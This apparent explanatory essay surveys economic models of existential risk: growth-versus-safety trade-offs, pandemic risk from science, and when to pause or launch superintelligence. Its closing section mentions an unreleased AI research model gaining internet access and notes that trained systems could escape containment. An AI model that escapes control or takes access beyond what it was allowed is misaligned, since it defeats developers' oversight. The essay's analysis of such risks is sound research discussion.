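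These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the 0.1% from Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate change and chose other values partly to make the curve easy to see. The simulation also assumes enormous sacrifices. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, and even that requires more than half of each year's technological gain. Three centuries after the peak, society would be giving up more than 95% of what it could consume. People would still be richer than today, but no government has ever restrained consumption on that scale.

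### Why survival depends on how people value wealth

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on a parameter, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption is C, the value of one more unit is C^(−γ). Doubling consumption halves that value if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

The planner balances two things. Consuming 1% more brings a benefit proportional to C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard, at a cost proportional to the hazard times the value of the future, V. Setting benefit equal to cost gives

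hazard ∝ C^(1−γ) ÷ V

| γ | Value of the future as people get richer | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Grows without limit, as fast as C^(1−γ) | Constant | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Grows steadily | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Above 1 | Approaches a ceiling | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

With γ at 2, for example, each doubling of consumption halves the benefit of consuming 1% more, while the value of the future, V, stays near its ceiling. The planner therefore keeps buying safety until the hazard has halved too. With γ below 1, the benefit of consuming 1% more grows as fast as V, so the planner never has a reason to lower the hazard further.

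Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that value the model gives the hopeful result, but 1.5 is not far from the threshold where the result changes. The estimates are also based on people's ordinary economic choices, which may be a poor guide to how governments weigh humanity's survival.

Even with γ above 1, progress can be too slow. If technology grows as t^k, so that its percentage growth rate keeps shrinking, survival is possible with the simulation's values only if k is above 5. A fixed number of researchers would produce this kind of growth. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly research gets harder across the US economy implies a k of only about 0.3. In this model, a world that stopped adding researchers would be almost as doomed as one that stopped progress altogether.

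### Danger from the discoveries themselves

So far the danger has come from having a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include transition risk by letting the hazard also depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology, so if policy doesn't respond, the risk at each level changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

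| ζ | Yearly hazard at twice the speed | Time at each level | Risk at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Half | Half |
| 1 | Twice as high | Half | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Half | Twice as high |

A ζ of 0 is pure state risk. A ζ of 1 means each experiment carries a fixed danger no matter when it takes place, as in the economist Charles Jones's models of technological risk. A ζ above 1 means experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once.

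Acceleration looks safer when policy responds well to it. Once society has started paying for safety, faster progress gives the planner a reason to spend more on it. With the simulation's values and a ζ of 2, briefly doubling the speed would cut the risk at each level by about a third instead of doubling it. But the planner would have to cut consumption by about 43% during the acceleration, and it's hard to imagine voters accepting that in a boom.

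The result also depends on safety spending that covers many experiments at once. For example, one system that monitors wastewater for new diseases can detect a leak from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore use this part of the model only to show that policy can change the answer, and they conclude that the effect of acceleration on transition risk remains ambiguous.

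### The speed that minimises risk

The growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in the revised paper, which considers both kinds of risk together, that it "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

An example shows why there can be a best speed. Suppose that getting through the next stage of technology at today's speed carries a 1% state risk and a 1% transition risk, and that ζ is 2.

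| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Today's | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Twice today's | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |

Today's speed is best here because the two risks are equal. If state risk were 4% and transition risk 1%, the best speed would be twice today's; with the figures reversed, it would be half. As the speed approaches zero, state risk grows without limit, so the best speed can't be zero unless the present level of technology is perfectly safe. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary, quotes the revised paper's statement that the best speed stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

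2PM argues that slowing progress usually makes catastrophe more likely, and that this defeats the case for technological pauses. That doesn't follow. The best speed may be above zero but still lower than today's, and nobody has measured either ζ or the balance between the two risks. The result also concerns the permanent growth rate of technology as a whole, so it has little bearing on delaying one dangerous technology for a year while vaccines, sensors and everything else keep improving.

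### When safety does not speed up

All the reassuring results assume that protection moves with technology or that policy responds well to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which neither happens. Technology makes the world more dangerous in proportion to its level, which grows as (1+t)^k. Safety measures improve on a timetable of their own and reduce the danger by a factor of (1+t)². The hazard is therefore

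δ = (1+t)^(k−2)

For any k below 1, adding this up over all future time gives a cumulative risk of 1 ÷ (1−k).

| k, the pace of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no progress) | 1 | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 or more | Infinite | Zero |

Here every increase in speed makes survival less likely, and stagnation is the safest choice because safety improves even without technological progress. When k is 1 or 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, so people might believe they were on their way to safety, but it falls too slowly for the total hazard to stay finite.

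The real world lies somewhere between this example and the one with a perfect planner. Some evidence suggests that societies do respond to risk. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of research spending and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. American medical research funding roughly follows the number of deaths each disease causes. After May 2020, about 5% of new academic papers were about COVID-19.

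But these are mostly responses to harm that people could already see. People can't respond after an existential catastrophe, so protection has to come from foresight or from smaller disasters that serve as warnings. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on reducing existential risk, even if they care little about the distant future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that without coordination, the Kuznets curve might not appear. Each country might wait for others to pay for safety, or fear falling behind if it paid alone.

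Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept much of this. They say that slowing technology can reduce the total risk if policy is bad enough for long enough. They also say that their model doesn't support the case against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth reduces risk in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Is the period of high risk temporary?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the world is in a "time of perils", a period of unusually high risk that will end if humanity survives it. He thinks proponents of this view have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the view. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's early model linked risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology, so a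 society could consume less without becoming much safer.

The 2024 model links the hazard directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers Thorstad's objection. It does so only in part, because people in the model can still always buy enough safety by giving up consumption. That is plausible for nuclear power or a polluting industry, where a country can pay for safer plants or do without them, but less so for a pathogen that a small group can make in secret. A wealthy society can pay for detectors, vaccines and inspections, but nobody knows whether these would reduce the hazard as fast as new methods of attack raised it. Whether the objection still holds therefore depends on how effective safety spending is.

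If he is right that the danger won't pass, the model gives no reason to speed up progress for the sake of long-run survival. Catastrophe would come eventually at any speed, but slowing progress before it reaches the most dangerous levels could delay the catastrophe for a long time.

The online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a related objection. If the present hazard is low and the coming peak is very high, stopping progress might be better than speeding through the peak. Suppose stopping means a hazard of 0.01% a year forever, while going on means a cumulative hazard of 1 and then permanent safety. Stopping gives about a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years, compared with 37% for going on. The two are equal at 10,000 years, and after that going on is better. The choice therefore depends on how much one cares about the very long run compared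 with the next few centuries.

The second group could still have a reason to wait. In the basic model, waiting never lowers the peak, because the hazard depends only on the level of technology. But if people spent a century waiting, at a risk of 0.01% a year, and learned how to reduce the cumulative risk of the crossing from 1 to 0.9, the wait would add 0.01 to the total cumulative risk and remove 0.1.

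### Does progress bring the end closer?

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what would happen if every kind of progress, including institutional and moral progress, moved ahead by one year. Economists usually count this as a lasting gain because it makes life better in every future year. Ord points out that they tend to assume an infinite future. If humanity will end one day, the value of moving ahead depends on what determines when it ends.

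Suppose life has a quality of 10 this year and improves by one point a year, and humanity has five years left.

| Case | Quality in each remaining year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 60 |
| Progress a year ahead, end date fixed | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 65 |
| Progress a year ahead, end a year sooner | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 50 |

If an outside event such as an asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, bringing progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the highest quality. If progress itself leads to the end, for example through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after its invention, the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year without gaining anything in return. The historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives can't show which case applies.

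Ord's argument conflicts less with the growth model than it may seem to. His second case resembles transition risk with a ζ of 1, where a dangerous discovery does its harm no matter when it arrives. Acceleration leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged but brings any catastrophe sooner, and the lives people would have lived in the meantime are lost. Acceleration can therefore be harmful even when it doesn't change cumulative risk. With state risk, by contrast, moving progress ahead by a year removes a year of danger and can prevent the catastrophe.

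Ord doesn't say which case is more likely or argue against progress. He notes that progress may still be better than permanent stagnation, and that people could speed up some kinds of progress more than others. But if speeding up everything is harmful and speeding up the protective parts is good, speeding up only the rest must be more harmful than speeding up everything.

### What a year of science is worth

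Clancy, an economist who wrote his report at the funder Open Philanthropy, quantified the trade-off for one danger, engineered pandemics. His model compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. Stopping makes people poorer and less healthy than they would have been, but it also delays by a year the period when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy assumes this period would otherwise begin around 2038.

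The benefits of science arrive slowly. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology, and that the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. By contrast, a virus released in one country could reach the others within weeks.

He explains the basic calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of danger gives each of them an additional chance d of dying. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The parent should want science to continue as long as 2d is below the sum of these gains, 0.386%, so the break-even value of d is about 0.2%. The full model adds population growth, the delays and a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. It gives break-even values of 0.13% to 0.15%.

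Clancy estimates the actual danger from a forecasting tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 14 biosecurity experts gave forecasts after debating each other. The table shows results from the version of the model that treats health more realistically. A value of 68 means a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving $68 to people who earn $50,000 a year.

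| Source of the estimate | Extra chance of dying per year | Value of a dollar spent on science |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 |
| Break-even | 0.1315% | 0 |

COVID-19 killed roughly 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. The superforecasters' figure equals one additional year like that every 48 years, and the experts' figure equals one every two and a half years. Even the experts' figure is less than a third of the break-even level. The results change little if the danger starts immediately instead of in 15 years.

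The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 during the dangerous period, and the experts' answers imply about 1 in 4,375. Using the experts' figures, the ordinary benefits of a year of science are worth about 0.0215 years, or eight days, of the world's present welfare. A 1 in 4,375 chance of losing the future outweighs that benefit if the future is worth more than about 0.0215 × 4,375, or roughly 95 years of present welfare. In Clancy's simpler health model, the threshold is 472 years. With the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is between 19,000 and 91,000 years.

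The answer therefore depends on which forecasts one believes and how much the distant future counts. Many people would value humanity's future at more than 500 years of present welfare, and for them the experts' figures are a reason to slow science down. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. However, their track record is on short-term questions and the expert group was small, so neither set of forecasts is a firm basis for a decision. Both groups also made their forecasts before AI models reached their current capabilities, which may have made engineered pandemics more likely than the forecasters expected.

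### What ends the dangerous period

Clancy and the growth theorists disagree mainly because they assume different things end the danger. In Clancy's main model, ordinary science starts the dangerous period, but something outside ordinary science ends it, such as an AI-driven transformation of society. Faster science therefore lengthens the dangerous period by starting it sooner. In the growth model, progress both starts and ends the dangerous period, so faster progress shortens it.

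Suppose that at today's speed of progress, the dangerous period would run from 2038 to 2070, with an extinction risk of about 0.023% a year, as the experts estimated. Suppose also that progress doubles in speed at the end of 2026.

| What sets the end date | Dangerous period | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 2038 to 2070 | 0.73% |
| Progress, which also speeds up | 2032 to 2048 | 0.37% |
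| Something that does not speed up | 2032 to 2070 | 0.87% |

The dates are invented, but the same acceleration halves the risk in one case and raises it by about a fifth in the other. Slowing science may also stop helping once researchers have published all the biology an attacker needs and only better AI is missing. A pause in biology would then forgo the benefits of that research without delaying the danger.

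The tournament offers some support for the idea that the danger will pass. After Clancy removes the effects of a possible AI transformation, the experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic falls from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' figure barely changes, from 0.06% to 0.05%. Clancy can't tell how much of the decline the forecasters attributed to better science and how much to laws, treaties and other protections that faster science might not bring sooner.

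## Timing models: when to introduce one dangerous technology

The growth models treat all technology as a single quantity. Governments and companies more often have to decide when to introduce one technology, such as superintelligence or a risky way of cooling the climate. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, some of which the technology might have removed.

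Most models of when to introduce a dangerous technology concern advanced AI. Their results range from launching immediately to waiting for decades, largely because they include different harms during the wait.

### The basic rule

The simplest model dates from 2021. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits it to Damon Binder. A background hazard h threatens humanity every year until somebody launches the technology. A safe launch ends that danger for good, and a failed launch causes extinction. If p is the chance that a launch fails, then launching after t years gives

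chance of success = e^(−h×t) × (1 − p)

The first part is the chance of surviving until the launch, which shrinks at the rate h. The second part is the chance that the launch is safe, which grows as research reduces p. Binder's rule is to wait until the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch is no higher than the background hazard rate h.

Suppose research reduces launch risk continuously at a rate r. The chance of a safe launch then rises by r × p a year, or by r × p ÷ (1 − p) as a proportion of itself. Setting this equal to h gives a threshold:

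p = h ÷ (r + h)

It is better to wait above the threshold and launch below it. The table applies this rule to a launch risk that starts at 10% and falls by 20% a year.

| Danger counted during the wait | Hazard per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.5% | 15 years |
| Destruction of one's own country | 1% | 4.8% | 3.7 years |
| Ordinary deaths of people alive today | 2.5% | 11.1% | None |

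In the first row, waiting raises the chance of success from 90% to 98%. In the last row, the starting risk is already below the threshold. Waiting a year would cut launch risk to 8.2%, but 2.5% of people would die in the meantime, so the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would fall from 90% to 89.5%.

The two results conflict. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 31% of the people alive today would die during the 15-year wait, so they do better with an immediate launch that has a 10% chance of killing them, but future generations do better if everyone waits. The middle row also shows that a government fearing for its own survival has a reason to launch at almost ten times the risk that is best for humanity's survival.

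Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With no safety progress, waiting has no benefit. If only extinction counts and launch risk falls by 2% a year, the best wait is 37 years. If the risk falls at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the best wait is under five years because the safety work is soon done.

If the background hazard never falls, the rule favours launching eventually, however dangerous the technology is, because extinction is otherwise certain. That conclusion no longer follows if the world can become safe in some other way. This simplified version also leaves out the value of life before the launch, so it counts an early failure and a late one as equally bad, although the late one gives people more years to live.

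### Economic growth in return for a risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. In the first of the paper's two models, society chooses how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. Jones says the risk figures are made up to illustrate the trade-off.

How long to run the AI depends on how much people value a year of life compared with what they consume in a year. Americans value it at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000, a ratio of about six. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk. That limit is ten here, but it falls to five if the annual risk is 2%. The American ratio is already above five, so in that case society should never turn the AI on.

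If the risk is 1%, society should run the AI until people are rich enough for the ratio to reach ten. How soon that happens depends on γ, which, as in the growth models, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| γ | Time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

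When γ is 1, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow enormously before people become too cautious to continue. That value rises much faster when γ is 2. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from one in three to one in 25, but economists have no firm basis for choosing γ at levels of wealth nobody has experienced.

In the second model, the choice is between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. All of the risk comes at the moment of adoption, and the table shows the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year.

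| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk several-fold. This benefit can be measured in the same units as the danger, since both change life expectancy.

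Giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but can push it above 90% if AI also doubles lifespans, because all later generations would live longer too. The higher figure holds only if society must adopt the AI now or never. A society that could adopt the same AI 20 years later, at a much lower risk, would lose little of a very long future by waiting.

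Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of waiting. One test modeled a six-month pause that cuts the AI's annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, after which the AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The pause helped only when extra consumption lost its value slowly and either the planner discounted the future little or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In most cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighed the gain in safety.

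Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years but suggested that many planners should not pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had returned choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the first version had missed, so the original table does not reliably show when a pause is worthwhile.

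### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom concludes that developing superintelligence could be worth a very high risk of extinction. The paper takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of existing people. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

The first calculation compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives a longer expected life if

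(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but launching at a risk that high is not the best choice if waiting could reduce it. The next table, drawn from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long to wait when safety research cuts launch risk by 10% a year.

| What counts | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all weighted equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
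| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| As above, with life twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, with some aversion to risk | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries that people would gain, so it usually lengthens the best wait. It can shorten the wait if life would be much better after the launch, because an impatient person wants that life sooner. Some results are very sensitive to the discount rate. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of only 1% a year, the best plan without discounting is to launch immediately, while with a 3% discount rate it is to wait 29 years.

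Even an infinitely good life after launch doesn't justify every risk. In that case, Bostrom's threshold is the same as Binder's, with h equal to the death rate plus the discount rate. With a death rate of 2.5%, a discount rate of 3%, and risk falling by 10% a year, the threshold is about 34%. If the risk is higher than that, people should still wait, because a better life after launch also makes it more important to be alive for it.

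The best date also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, and someone living in misery has less to lose. A policy that gives priority to the worse off therefore favours an earlier launch. Bostrom rejects the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would instead give more weight to the young, who can wait longer. He rejects it partly because old people seem to value their remaining time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

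### Fast development, then a short pause

The models so far assume that launch risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. They would solve the easiest problems first. In the paper's scenarios, launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year at first, then 25%, then 5% or 10%, and finally 2%.

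Suppose the risk is 50% when the system is ready, and the first two stages last four months and one year. After these stages, the risk is about 25%. Another five years, with the risk falling 5% a year, reduces it only to 19%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a fairly short pause, and Bostrom finds that the best length is often between a few months and a few years.

If safety progress is slow before the system exists and fast afterwards, it can be better to develop the system sooner and use some of the time saved to pause before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

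A fixed pause is worse than one that depends on evidence. Bostrom also models a series of safety tests in which riskier systems fail more often. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can identify a clearly terrible system. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures.

The best time to launch also depends on changes in ordinary mortality. Waiting becomes more dangerous if new AI tools spread biological weapons before the launch, and much less dangerous if medicine slows ageing without superintelligence. For example, if the death rate fell by 90% five years from now, a 50-year wait would expose existing people to about as much risk of death as 9.5 years at today's rate.

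Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might conclude it had been pointless and refuse a later one that was needed. It could push development into secret military projects or less cooperative countries, and a temporary halt could become permanent. Bostrom prefers a pause by the leading developer, because it needs no new system of enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. At present, that would limit it to a few months. Government and international bans could last longer, but they carry more risk of concentrating power or of never ending.

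### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The result depends largely on leaving out future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström raises this in *Full speed ahead!* and adds that many people alive today care what happens after they die. If only humanity's long-run survival matters, Binder's rule no longer counts ordinary deaths and again gives a 15-year wait. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which found that even very long delays could be justified on that basis if they reduced existential risk.

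He has replied to critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that philosophers normally work out what each moral view implies. He also argues that governments already favour current citizens heavily over distant generations. That is true, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. His reply is a good defence of studying the question this way, but not a reason to base policy on the answer.

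Bostrom's paper says that its analysis supports no particular policy. Häggström fears that policymakers will act on it anyway, and accuses Bostrom of arguing boldly for speed while keeping a modest disclaimer to fall back on. Bostrom has conceded that people may quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration.

The lifespan assumption matters almost as much. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never comparison would fall from 97% to 33%. Its effect on timing is also large. When all years of life count equally, including those before the launch, Bostrom's threshold is

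p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In the earlier example, with a starting risk of 10% that falls by 20% a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy gives a threshold of 10.8%, so the best plan is to launch immediately. A 60-year life expectancy gives 3.7% and a wait of about five years. Even if the treatments worked, some people might not receive them.

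Another objection concerns consent. Häggström argues that nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population supports it, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Replying to a similar complaint about people's preferences, he said that the outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people can influence it. That may be a fair prediction, but it doesn't show that the gamble is acceptable.

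The calculation also treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that his model in *The A.I. Dilemma* does the same, and notes that many people would want more caution about extinction. Under this calculation, killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years of life would be roughly an even trade, which almost everyone would reject.

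Years of waiting with weaker systems may do little for safety if researchers can learn to control a system only by studying one of similar ability. Bostrom's version with a finished system includes this possibility, but the table of waiting times does not. The best time to delay therefore depends on when researchers learn the most and when the danger begins.

### Before, during or after training

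Gan compares pauses at different points in an 18-month period of AI development that carries a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure. The value of a month's pause is

hazard avoided = monthly rate at which research reduces later hazard × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting

At the start, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard, a continuous rate of 0.086 a month. The cumulative hazard still ahead is 1.39 and waiting adds only 0.002 a month, so pausing reduces total hazard by a net of about 0.117 a month. Later, less hazard remains ahead and the current model is more dangerous to keep running, so from about month 16 a pause with ordinary safety research does more harm than good.

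This favours an early pause unless later research is much better. Gan tests a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research compute to safety:

| Safety research on the strongest models | Early knowledge that remains useful | Best time to start | Risk if the pause comes first | Risk at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | Immediately | 15% | 15% |
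| Three times as productive | All | Immediately | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting until the middle of development helps noticeably only when stronger models make research more productive and early findings lose much of their value. Even then, it lowers the risk by three percentage points. In a related model, Gan found that doing extra safety research early, instead of spreading it evenly, reduced the risk by 0.5 to 8.5 points. All these figures depend on assumed rates of safety progress.

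Gan's results favour an earlier pause than Bostrom's, mainly because their models differ on when AI is dangerous. Bostrom's models assume that AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so a company can study a finished system before then without risking a catastrophe. In Gan's models, danger builds up while the company trains and runs each model. An unreleased OpenAI research model gained internet access in September 2026, which supports Gan's assumption.

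| When the delay comes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The stronger system does not exist yet, so nobody can lose control of it | Researchers have only weaker systems to study |
| During training | Researchers can test intermediate versions and stop if they find a problem | Some of the danger has already begun |
| After training, before full use | Researchers can study the system itself | The system could escape, or someone could steal it |

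A long delay after training makes sense only if the company can contain the system. If it can't, the delay should come before training, even if research is less productive then. Companies can also split the delay into a series of shorter pauses. A pause after training one model is also a pause before training the next, so researchers can study each new system before anyone builds a more dangerous one. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would come after training.
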